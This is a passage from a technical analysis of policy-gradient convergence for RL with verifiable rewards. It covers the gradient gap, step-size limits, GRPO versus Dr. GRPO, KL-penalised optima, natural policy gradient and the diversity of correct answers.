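$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_k w_k,\qquad \|w_k\|\le 1,$$

where $w_k$ is the direction and $\eta_k$ the length. Policy gradient with learning rate $\alpha$ fits this form if $w_k$ is the gradient divided by its norm and $\eta_k$ is $\alpha$ times that norm.

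### The Gradient Gap

For a single prompt $x$, let $g^+$ be the mean of the score $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's correct responses, and $g^-$ the mean over its wrong ones. Suk and Duan call the difference $g^+-g^-$ the Gradient Gap.

The log-derivative trick gives $\nabla p$ in two ways. Summing over correct responses gives $\nabla p=p\,g^+$. The wrong responses have total probability $1-p$, so summing over them gives $-\nabla p=(1-p)\,g^-$. Therefore

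$$g^+-g^-=\frac{\nabla p}{p}+\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The policy gradient is thus $p(1-p)$ times the gap. The derivative of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ with respect to $p$ is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so the gap is the gradient of the log-odds. It points in the same direction as the policy gradient but lacks the factor $p(1-p)$, which makes the policy gradient tiny when the model nearly always fails.

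### What one update does to the log-odds

Let $\Delta\mu_k=w_k\cdot(g^+-g^-)$ be the alignment of an update with the gap. It is positive when the two vectors form an acute angle. In the bandit version of the analysis, the score of a response has norm at most $G_o$ and changes by at most $L_o$ times the distance the parameters move. For $\eta_k\le 1/(2\sqrt{L_o})$, Suk and Duan prove that

$$\left|\log\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}-\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}-\Delta\mu_k\,\eta_k\right|\le (L_o+8G_o^2)\,\eta_k^2 .$$

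The proof starts from the fact that an update multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by exactly the average of $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ over the correct responses divided by its average over the wrong ones. To first order in $\eta_k$, the logarithm of this factor is $\Delta\mu_k\eta_k$, and the bounds on the score limit the size of the higher-order terms.

The gain is linear in the step length and the possible error is quadratic, so a short enough step always helps. If also

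$$\eta_k\le\frac{\max(\Delta\mu_k,0)}{2(L_o+8G_o^2)},$$

the error is at most half the gain. Adding up the gains gives the convergence theorem:

$$\log\frac{p_K}{1-p_K}\ \ge\ \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{S_K}{2},\qquad S_K=\sum_{k<K}\max(\Delta\mu_k,0)\,\eta_k .$$

Raising $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.5 increases the log-odds by 9.2, so $S_K=18.4$ is enough. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.99 takes almost the same $S_K$. The bound applies to the success probability of the final policy.

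Training stagnates if $S_K$ stays bounded. If $S_K$ never exceeds $C$ and $(L_o+8G_o^2)\sum_k\eta_k^2$ never exceeds $C'$, the odds of success grow by a factor of at most $e^{C+C'}$. (The printed theorem has the wrong sign in the exponent, but its proof gives this bound.) With $p_0=0.01$ and $C+C'=3$, the success probability never exceeds 0.17. Suk and Duan also prove that, under the same bound on the step sizes, $p$ can approach 1 only if $S_K$ goes to infinity.

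Whether $S_K$ goes to infinity depends on the gap along the whole run. For a tabular policy with $M$ correct and $N$ wrong responses, the equation for $dp/dt$ in the last section implies that the gap's length is always at least $\sqrt{1/M+1/N}$. In principle, this guarantees that $S_K$ goes to infinity, but the guarantee has no practical value when there are $2^{100}$ correct responses. Suk and Duan note that the gap may vanish for a real language model.

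### A linear rate and the 1/t lower bound

If the alignment never falls below some $\Delta\mu>0$, a fixed and sufficiently small step length $\eta$ gives

$$1-p_K\le\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,e^{-\frac12\Delta\mu\,\eta K}.$$

This is consistent with the lower bound of Mei and colleagues, under which the shortfall cannot shrink faster than $1/t$, because their bound applies to plain gradient steps with a learning rate of at most 1. Keeping the step length fixed amounts to using a learning rate of $\eta/\|\nabla p\|$, which grows without limit.

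In the two-response model, the correct response has score $(1-p,\,-(1-p))$ and the wrong one $(-p,\,p)$, so the gap between them is $(1,-1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$ at every $p$. A step of length $\eta$ along this gap raises the log-odds by exactly $\sqrt2\,\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.99 takes 65 steps. Mei, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization*, proved more generally that normalising the softmax policy gradient gives an error of order $e^{-ct}$ after $t$ steps. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) likewise proves sublinear convergence for every constant learning rate and linear convergence for a suitable adaptive one.

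GRPO lies between the plain gradient and steps of fixed length. Dividing the gradient by the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ changes the two-response equation to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2},$$

and integrating gives a time of $(1-2p_0)/\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ to reach one half.

| Update | Speed of the log-odds | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.0001 to 0.5 | Shortfall late in training |
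|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $2p(1-p)$ | 54 | 5,009 | about $1/(2t)$ |
| GRPO, exact standard deviation | $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 9.9 | 100 | about $1/t^2$ |
| Steps of fixed length | $\sqrt2$ | 3.2 | 6.5 | proportional to $e^{-\sqrt2\,t}$ |

The unit of time varies between rows, so times are best compared within a row. Making the initial success probability 100 times smaller multiplies the time by about 93 for the plain gradient, by 10 for GRPO, and by 2 for steps of fixed length.

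GRPO's figures assume that it knows the standard deviation exactly, when in fact it estimates it from a group of $G$ responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for a finite group. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, with $0<k<G$, GRPO's step before clipping and the KL term is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

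where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the mean scores of the group's correct and wrong responses. At $p=0.05$, a group of 8 yields on average only 54% of the large-group update, and it takes 69 responses to reach 95%.

The slowdown is much greater for very hard prompts. At $p=0.0001$ and $G=16$, almost every group has no correct response and contributes nothing, and nearly all the others have exactly one. The average multiplier is about $p\sqrt{G-1}=0.0004$ instead of $\sqrt p=0.01$. In the two-response model, this lengthens the time to reach 0.5 from 100 units to roughly 1,300. GRPO gets the square-root speedup only when $Gp$ is near 1 or above. Below that, its average update is proportional to $p$, like the plain gradient's, but a few times larger.

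### Steps that are too long

The quadratic error in the log-odds inequality can outweigh the gain. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which every update has an alignment of at least $\Delta\mu>0$, yet $p$ falls at every step and tends to zero. The collapse happens for any constant step length between

$$\frac{60\,\Delta\mu}{L_o+G_o^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{2\sqrt{L_o+G_o^2}} .$$

The problem has one correct response, two wrong ones and two parameters. The first parameter raises the logit of one wrong response and lowers the other's by the same amount, while the second raises the logit of the correct response. Each update takes a large step along the first parameter, away from the wrong response that is currently more likely, and slightly lowers the correct response's logit. To first order, the large step raises the probability of success. But it is so large that the other wrong response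 becomes just as likely as the first one was, and the next update reverses it. The large steps therefore cancel, while the small decreases in the correct response's logit accumulate.

With $G_o=1$ and $\eta=0.5$, the first-order term predicts that the log-odds will rise by 0.011 per step. They actually fall by 0.0028 per step, and $p$ drops from 0.33 to 0.03 over 1,000 steps. At the start, the convergence theorem covers only step sizes below 0.0014.

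Suk and Duan call the threshold sharp, which is true of how it depends on the alignment and the score but not of its constants. The longest step proved safe and the shortest step proved harmful differ by a factor of 540 to 960. The harmful directions are also chosen by hand and are not policy gradients. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that exact softmax policy gradient converges with any constant learning rate, and in the two-response model no step along the gap is too long. So the collapse theorem proves that positive alignment alone does not prevent collapse, but not that GRPO collapses at a high learning rate.

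Suk and Duan give a reason to expect trouble in practice. In their example, the second-order term in the log-odds is $\frac{\eta^2}{2}(V_+ - V_-)$, where $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the variances of the score along $w_k$ among correct and wrong responses. A language model can usually be wrong in many more ways than it can be right, which would make the term negative.

### Why long responses need shorter steps

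Applied to a response of $T$ tokens, the bandit theorem is very pessimistic. Since $G_o$ can be as large as $G_pT$, where $G_p$ bounds one token's score, the safe step shrinks like $1/T^2$. Suk and Duan's token-level theorem improves this to roughly $1/T$. Let $T_{\max}$ be the longest possible response, $T_{\text{typ}}$ a measure of typical length that is at least the mean, and $L_p$ the smoothness constant for one token. The main condition on a step with positive alignment is

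$$\eta_k\le\frac{\Delta\mu_k/2}{L_pT_{\max}+G_p^2\,\min\!\big\{\tfrac{T_{\text{typ}}}{1-p_k},\;8T_{\max}^2\big\}},$$

together with a cap that does not depend on the alignment. The conclusion is the same lower bound on the log-odds as before.

The improvement arises because each token's score averages to zero, given the text before it. A sum of $T$ such terms typically has size of order $\sqrt T$, not $T$, so its square grows like $T$. This holds over all responses, but not over the correct or wrong ones separately, because conditioning on whether a response is correct changes the distribution of its tokens. The gap compares those two groups. Moving from the overall average to the average for each group introduces a factor of $1/(1-p)$, because wrong responses can be very unlike the average response when they are rare.

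When this term dominates, doubling the typical response length halves the permitted step, and raising $p$ from $0.5$ to $0.99$ divides it by 50. The permitted step stops shrinking once the bandit bound becomes the weaker restriction. With $T_{\text{typ}}=500$ and $T_{\max}=2{,}000$, that happens at $1-p\approx0.000016$.

A second collapse theorem supports the dependence on length. In its example, the only correct response is one particular token repeated $T_{\max}$ times, and steps larger than a constant times $\Delta\mu/(L_p\sqrt{T_{\max}}+G_p^2T_{\max})$ can drive success to zero. The factor of $1-p$ has no such support, because $p$ only falls in the example and so $1-p$ never gets small. Suk and Duan point out that the factor affects their upper bound but not their lower bound.

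### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

For a single prompt, with constants left out and $L_p$ small, the step lengths compare as follows:

$$\underbrace{\|g^+-g^-\|\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{T}}_{\text{GRPO}}\qquad \underbrace{\|g^+-g^-\|\;p(1-p)}_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}\qquad \underbrace{\|g^+-g^-\|\,\frac{1-p}{T}}_{\text{permitted}}$$

GRPO's step length scales correctly with $T$, which Suk and Duan see as the reason dividing by response length stabilises training. Near $p=1$, however, GRPO's steps shrink only like $\sqrt{1-p}$, while the permitted step length shrinks like $1-p$. A learning rate that just meets the condition at $p=0.5$ therefore produces steps ten times the permitted length at $p=0.99$. They suggest that this overshoot may be why training stalls below 100% success.

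That remains a conjecture, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt it. The condition is sufficient for progress but not necessary. Their bandit theorem implies that GRPO without the length division never overshoots on a single prompt, at any $p$, if its learning rate is small enough. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for log-linear policies with exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt, and no interaction between prompts. In that setting, GRPO with a fixed learning rate improves the expected success probability on every prompt at every step. If overshoot near $p=1$ does cause stalling, it must come from learning rates above the conservative limits in these results.

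Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to address bias, not step size. GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length, so a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one. This favours long wrong answers. Among correct answers, short ones get the stronger push. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, reward rose similarly under both methods, but wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO.

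These findings are compatible with Suk and Duan's analysis, which replaces the separate lengths with one typical length. Dividing by the same number for all responses can shorten the steps without favouring long or short answers. Liu and colleagues' code uses a constant for this, such as the maximum number of tokens. Without any divisor, the loss would be about 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). However, a constant does not adapt to changes in response length. If typical responses grow from 500 to 5,000 tokens during training, GRPO's steps become ten times shorter relative to Dr. GRPO's.

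Ge and colleagues give a separate argument for dividing by the standard deviation. In their model, the curvature of a prompt's success probability is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, so a prompt with a low standard deviation has low curvature and can take a longer step. They prove stationarity bounds for both GRPO and the plain gradient, and the GRPO bound is better if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4.

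Their experiments support this only under some conditions. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GRPO was ahead of the unnormalised method by about 3 percentage points on easier prompts and 7 on harder ones after 300 steps. With the 7B model on a training set it had largely solved, the two methods ended within one standard deviation of each other across random seeds.

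### Many prompts, one update

Suk and Duan extend the token-level theorem to many prompts by treating the prompt as the first part of the response, drawn from a distribution that training does not change. The success probability $p$ becomes the average $J$, the gap becomes $\nabla J/(J(1-J))$, and the rest of the proof carries over.

This batch gap can be short even when the prompts' own gaps all point in the same direction. For example, if two equally frequent prompts have success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and identical gaps, then $J(1-J)$ is 0.25 while the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099. The batch gap is therefore 25 times shorter than either prompt's gap, and the permitted step shrinks by the same factor.

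The theorem also does not guarantee that $S_K$ keeps growing. In the one-parameter example at the end of the last section, the theorem holds, but $S_K$ stays bounded as gradient ascent from $\theta=-1$ climbs towards $J=0.5$.

GRPO also follows a different direction from the batch gap, because it divides each prompt's gradient by that prompt's own standard deviation. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, with large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average of $p$. This changes only the speed of training when there is one prompt, but with several prompts it can change where training converges. In the same one-parameter example, the plain gradient gets stuck from any starting point below $\theta=-0.37$, while GRPO gets stuck only from below $-0.61$. From higher starting points, GRPO settles at $\theta=0.61$, where the average success probability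 is 0.675, slightly under the best possible 0.69. Success on the first prompt is nearly certain there, but success on the second is less likely than at the best average.

The effect of the reweighting depends on the training set. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that dividing by the standard deviation raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the total gradient weight from 13.9% to 24.7%. Suk and Duan avoid the mismatch by assuming that the trainer filters out prompts with extreme success rates, which keeps the prompts' gaps and the batch gap comparable up to constants.

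A shared step may also point the wrong way for some prompts, which is a harder problem. On a single prompt, the theorem sets the step to zero whenever the alignment is negative, but a batch update cannot do this for only some of its prompts. Ge and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of 100 GSM8K prompts while training the 1.5B model. The gradients were nearly orthogonal at first but became more coupled as training went on, so updates for one prompt affected others more.

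### Experiments

Suk and Duan simulated the conflict between prompts with a bandit that has 100 possible answers. Each prompt is a vector of ten numbers, and the correct answer is the one with the highest score under a fixed linear rule. They trained on prompts with success probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1. They then tracked 500 random prompts, some of which converged quickly while others did not improve. Prompts improved faster when their cumulative alignment stayed close to that of the training prompts.

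The paper attributes the failures to overshooting. The simulation cannot distinguish overshooting from conflict, because $S_K$ counts only positive alignments. If a prompt's alignment is often negative, its log-odds of success fall at any step length.

The language model experiments used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One run used GSM8K for 3,000 steps, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and responses of at most 256 tokens. The other two used competition problems, one from DAPO-17k for 1,051 steps and one from DeepScaleR for 733, both with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Each step used four prompts, with four responses per prompt. Suk and Duan estimated the cumulative alignment from the gradients and plotted it against accuracy on held-out problems. In all three runs, the relationship resembled the predicted S-shaped curve.

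This tests only the curve, and fairly weakly. Cumulative alignment can only grow, and accuracy usually rises during training, so a plot of one against the other will slope upwards under almost any theory. The alignment estimate also depends on the success rate, because it involves dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The runs do not test the threshold, since each dataset had a single learning rate. GSM8K had both the shortest responses and the highest learning rate, but it also had the easiest problems. Testing the threshold would require raising the learning rate until accuracy began to fall, at several response lengths and success rates.

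## What a KL penalty makes the model converge to

With a KL penalty, the best policy still fails with some probability, and how often it fails depends on the base model.

### The base model, reweighted

Take one prompt and let the policy be any distribution over responses. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalised objective gives

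$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. The optimum is therefore the base model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then normalised. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior. The entropy bonus from the earlier section is the special case where the reference policy is uniform.

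With a 0/1 reward, every correct response gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every wrong one gets 1, so

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

The penalty limits the rise in the log-odds of success to $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. A prompt with an initial success probability of $p_0=0.1$ ends at 0.9996, but one with $p_0=0.000001$ ends at only about 0.02.

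| $p_0$ | Limit at $\beta=1$ | Limit at $\beta=0.1$ | Limit at $\beta=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.9996 | above 0.999999 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0000027 | 0.02 | 0.99999 |
| $10^{-12}$ | $2.7\times10^{-12}$ | 0.00000002 | 0.07 |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/p_0)$ from the base model, where $p_0$ is the base model's probability of success. For $p_0=10^{-6}$ this minimum is 13.8, so with a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is at least 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1 for success. For $p_0=0.1$ the minimum penalty is only 0.23.

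The same coefficient therefore sets very different target success probabilities for different prompts. Converging to a success probability of 0.9 requires $\beta=0.45$ if $p_0=0.5$, 0.23 if $p_0=0.1$, and 0.06 if $p_0=10^{-6}$. Dymetman proposes choosing the target success probability first and computing $\beta$ from it, which requires an estimate of $p_0$. The base model's chance of success, a simple case of what theorists call coverage, limits both the success probability that penalised training can reach and how fast it gets there.

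As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\pi_\beta$ approaches the base model conditioned on being correct. The probability of wrong responses goes to zero, and the correct ones keep their relative probabilities. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, every distribution over correct responses is optimal, and the one training reaches depends on the algorithm.

### Penalties in use in 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeekMath* used $\beta=0.04$, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) still gives as an example of a common value. Many projects have since dropped the penalty, as *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Learn from the Gap* (2026) both note. *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open models, found that removing it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the reference model did not fit in GPU memory alongside the policy.

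Direct comparisons suggest that small penalties make little difference to scores. Removing the penalty from the GRPO run in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) had a negligible effect on final performance. *AGPO* (2026), which trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a variant of GRPO, reports 77.2% accuracy on the MATH benchmark with no penalty, 76.8% with $\beta=0.0005$ and 76.3% with $\beta=0.001$.

Some recent work still uses the penalty, though. *Euston* (2026) kept a coefficient of 0.001 in a run with a 0/1 reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) retains the term and varies its strength by domain, noting that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In small experiments with a reward only at the end, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO's error grew during training when the penalty was removed. However, that penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, so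 it guarded against stale data and did not keep the model close to its starting point.

At coefficients like these, the optimum is almost fully correct. With $\beta=0.04$, any prompt with $p_0$ above $1.4\times10^{-11}$ has a limiting success rate above one half, and with $\beta=0.001$ the threshold is around $10^{-434}$. If a run with such a coefficient stalls at 60% accuracy, the KL-regularised optimum does not explain the stall.

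### GRPO as a recursion

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which changes as the model improves. Mroueh works out the effect on a single prompt, using a version of GRPO without clipping. Each iteration freezes the previous policy, computes the advantages from that policy's success probability $p$, and finds the best new policy for those advantages.

With a small constant $\kappa$ added to the variance, let $s(p)=\sqrt{p(1-p)+\kappa}$. A correct response has advantage $\omega_+=(1-p)/s(p)$ and a wrong one has $-\omega_-=-p/s(p)$. The ratio of new to old probabilities turns an average over the old policy's responses into an average over the new policy's, so the new policy maximises

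$$\omega_+\Pr_\pi(\text{correct})-\omega_-\Pr_\pi(\text{wrong})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Mroueh calls this a weighted contrastive loss because it raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones, with weights that depend on $p$. The weights are 3 for correct responses and 0.33 for wrong ones at $p=0.1$, and the reverse at $p=0.9$.

The objective is the penalised one from before, with rewards $\omega_+$ and $-\omega_-$ in place of 1 and 0. Only their difference matters, and it equals $1/s(p)$. The reweighting formula therefore gives

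$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{1}{\beta\,s(p_{n-1})}.$$

Solving for $p_n$ reproduces the recursion in Mroueh's theorem:

$$p_n=\left[1+\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta\,s(p_{n-1})}\Big)\right]^{-1}.$$

Every iteration starts again from the base model's log-odds, and the previous policy affects only the size of the shift, so the gains do not accumulate. Since $s(p)$ is never much above one half, the shift is at least about $2/\beta$, twice the shift under the plain reward. For $\beta=0.1$ and $p_0=10^{-6}$, every iterate has a success probability above 0.997, compared with 0.02 under the plain penalised objective.

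### Fixed points

If the sequence $p_n$ converges, its limit is a fixed point, a value $p^*$ that the recursion maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above $p_0$ whenever $p_0$ is strictly between 0 and 1. This holds because the shift in the log-odds is always positive. For the same reason, every iterate after the first policy beats the base model, whether or not the sequence converges.

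The iteration can have several fixed points. With $\beta=1$, $p_0=0.1$ and $\kappa=10^{-5}$, they are at 0.453, at 0.967 and extremely close to 1. Starting from the base model, the success probability rises from 0.1 to 0.757, falls to 0.534 and then 0.452, and settles at 0.453. The success probability can therefore fall during training even when every iteration is solved perfectly.

Convergence to a nearby fixed point is guaranteed if the recursion's slope there is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which means

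$$\beta>\frac{p^*(1-p^*)\,|2p^*-1|}{2\,\big[p^*(1-p^*)+\kappa\big]^{3/2}}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.09 at the lowest fixed point, 2.6 at the middle one and practically zero at the highest. With $\beta=1$, the lowest and highest attract nearby values and the middle one repels them. The theorem is local, so it doesn't cover a sequence that starts far from a fixed point.

A large coefficient does not always satisfy the condition, because $p^*$ depends on $\beta$. In Mroueh's plots, the recursion does not settle for $\beta=5$ and $p_0=0.001$. The fixed point for these values is about 0.0086, where the condition requires $\beta$ above 5.3. The success probability jumps from 0.001 to 0.35, falls to 0.0015 and rises again to 0.14.

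### What the recursion assumes

The main assumption of the analysis is that each iteration finds the exact maximiser over all possible policies. The analysis also assumes that the algorithm uses the exact success probability, that prompts do not interact, and that there is no clipping.

With exact maximisation, a harder prompt can end with a higher success rate than an easier one. With $\beta=1$, the prompt with $p_0=0.1$ ends at 0.453, but a prompt with $p_0=0.01$ jumps to 0.996 in one iteration and then converges to nearly 1. The harder prompt's rare successes have an advantage of about 10, which makes the first exact update large enough to skip the lower fixed points.

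A further theorem by Mroueh covers imperfect optimisation. If the extra errors made in each iteration add up to at most $\delta^*$ in total variation distance, the trained policy's success probability ends within $2\delta^*$ of the fixed point. The result rests more on this assumed limit on the errors than on an analysis of gradient descent, and the bound is trivial once $\delta^*$ reaches one half.

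The accompanying experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for one epoch with $\beta=0.1$ and groups of 16. Average success on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on some problems moved quickly to 1 and others oscillated, as the recursion can. But under the recursion with $\beta=0.1$, every prompt with $p_0$ above roughly $2\times10^{-9}$ converges to almost certain success, so the run ended far from the predicted limit.

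Mroueh also notes that problems with an initial success rate of zero hardly improved, and takes this as support for the theory. But those rates came from 50 samples per problem. A problem with $p_0=0.001$ will usually show no success in 50 samples, yet the recursion would raise its success rate to 1. The more natural explanation is that a group of 16 responses to such a problem rarely contains a correct one to learn from.

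### The penalty that GRPO's code applies

The usual implementation of GRPO does not follow the gradient of the KL penalty in its stated objective. For each sampled token, it computes $q-1-\log q$, where $q$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. This quantity averages to the correct KL divergence, but the code differentiates it with the samples held fixed and so ignores the policy's effect on which tokens are sampled. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the resulting gradient is biased.

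If the whole response counts as one action, the biased gradient is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum for that penalty:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda>1$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a plain 0/1 reward, the failure probability is $\beta(1-p_0)/\Lambda$, which is always below $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 0.91 for $p_0=0.1$ and 0.90 for $p_0=10^{-6}$, instead of 0.9996 and 0.02. A change in how the code estimates the penalty thus nearly removes the dependence on the base model from the limit, though not from the time needed to reach it.

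Shah and colleagues compared four ways of applying the KL penalty when training 7B and 8B models on mathematics. Adding the log-probability ratio to the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, produced better models than the biased alternatives. GRPO's version was stable, but several runs that differentiated the log-ratio directly became unstable. The gradient from that method averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects GRPO's estimator by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its old one.

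### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient removes the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ that makes plain gradient ascent slow on rare responses. It measures the length of a step by how much it changes the policy, using the Fisher information matrix

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)^{\top}\big].$$

For a small parameter change $d$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac12d^\top F d$. The update is $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta F^{\dagger}\nabla J$, where $J$ here includes the penalty and $F^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $F$, used because $F$ is singular.

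For a tabular softmax policy, this can be solved by hand. Let $g(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. The gradient's component for response $y$ is $\pi_\theta(y)\,(g(y)-\bar g)$, where $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ under the policy. Multiplying any vector $d$ by $F$ gives components $\pi_\theta(y)\,(d(y)-\bar d)$. So $d=g$ is a solution, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ has cancelled. Up to a constant added to all logits, the update is

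$$\theta_{t+1}(y)=\theta_t(y)+\eta\,\big[r(y)-\beta\big(\theta_t(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\big].$$

The optimal logits are $\theta^*(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$, again up to a constant, and subtracting them from both sides leaves

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*=(1-\eta\beta)\,(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

Each step multiplies the error by exactly $1-\eta\beta$. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, prove this as the starting point for a study of momentum. For training that starts at the base model, the log-odds after $t$ steps are

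$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^t}{\beta}.$$

With $\eta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a prompt's success probability rises from $p_0=0.1$ to 0.987 after ten steps and converges to 0.9996. Without a penalty, the log-odds rise by $\eta$ at every step. Going from $p_0=0.0001$ to 0.5 then takes 9.2 units of time, however many correct responses there are, while the plain gradient takes at least 5,009.

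A learning rate of $\eta=1/\beta$ makes the error factor zero, so a single step reaches the optimum. Mroueh's exact iterations are steps of this kind, with GRPO's advantages as the reward. Smaller steps can converge to a different limit. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the success rate on the prompt with $p_0=0.01$ converges to its lowest fixed point, 0.146, instead of jumping to nearly 1. The limit of GRPO with a KL penalty can therefore depend on how fully each iteration solves its optimization problem.

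These rates require exact gradients. Wang and colleagues show that when the gradient is estimated from samples, the reward part of the update becomes $r(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ for each response drawn. A correct response with probability $10^{-6}$ would still take about a million draws to find, and its logit would then jump by $10^6\eta$ divided by the batch size.

### Diversity among correct answers

Equally rewarded responses keep their relative probabilities under the exact reweighting. For two correct responses $y$ and $y'$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ cancels:

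$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_\beta(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds for every $\beta$. It also holds for every iterate of Mroueh's recursion. Exact natural policy gradient from the base model preserves it at every step, because each update adds the same amount to both logits.

Suppose the base model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.09 and by a rare one with probability 0.01. If training raises total success to nearly 1, these probabilities rise to about 0.9 and 0.1. The common method is still nine times as likely as the rare one, but the chance of seeing the rare one at least once in eight attempts rises from 8% to 57%. In this idealised setting, RLVR makes every correct answer more likely.

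GX-Chen and colleagues refer to mode collapse in their paper's title because the optimum never evens out the probabilities of the different methods. If the base model strongly prefers one correct answer, so will the trained model, even with a weaker penalty. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the penalty also preserves the base model's share of those, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out. The optimum fails to add diversity, but it cannot explain the actual loss of diversity that experiments on RLVR often find.

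The plain gradient is one possible cause, because without a penalty it widens the lead of the most likely correct response, as the tabular equations showed. With a penalty and exact gradients, a tabular policy must eventually return to the base model's probability ratios among correct responses, because the penalized objective has no other stationary point. If the penalty is weak, though, this may take far longer than any real training run.

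Random sampling can also make a correct method rare even when the objective favours keeping it. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated GRPO on 300 possible responses, with two sets of correct responses representing two methods. Even when both methods started out equally likely, random differences in how often each was sampled made their probabilities diverge, and more so with smaller samples. In a further 900 runs with $\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.05, where the objective always favoured keeping both methods, 92.4% reached a point within 1,000 steps where one method was expected to appear less than once per sampled group. Only 2.6% of those recovered within 200 more steps, although that may be too few steps for such weak penalties to restore a lost method.

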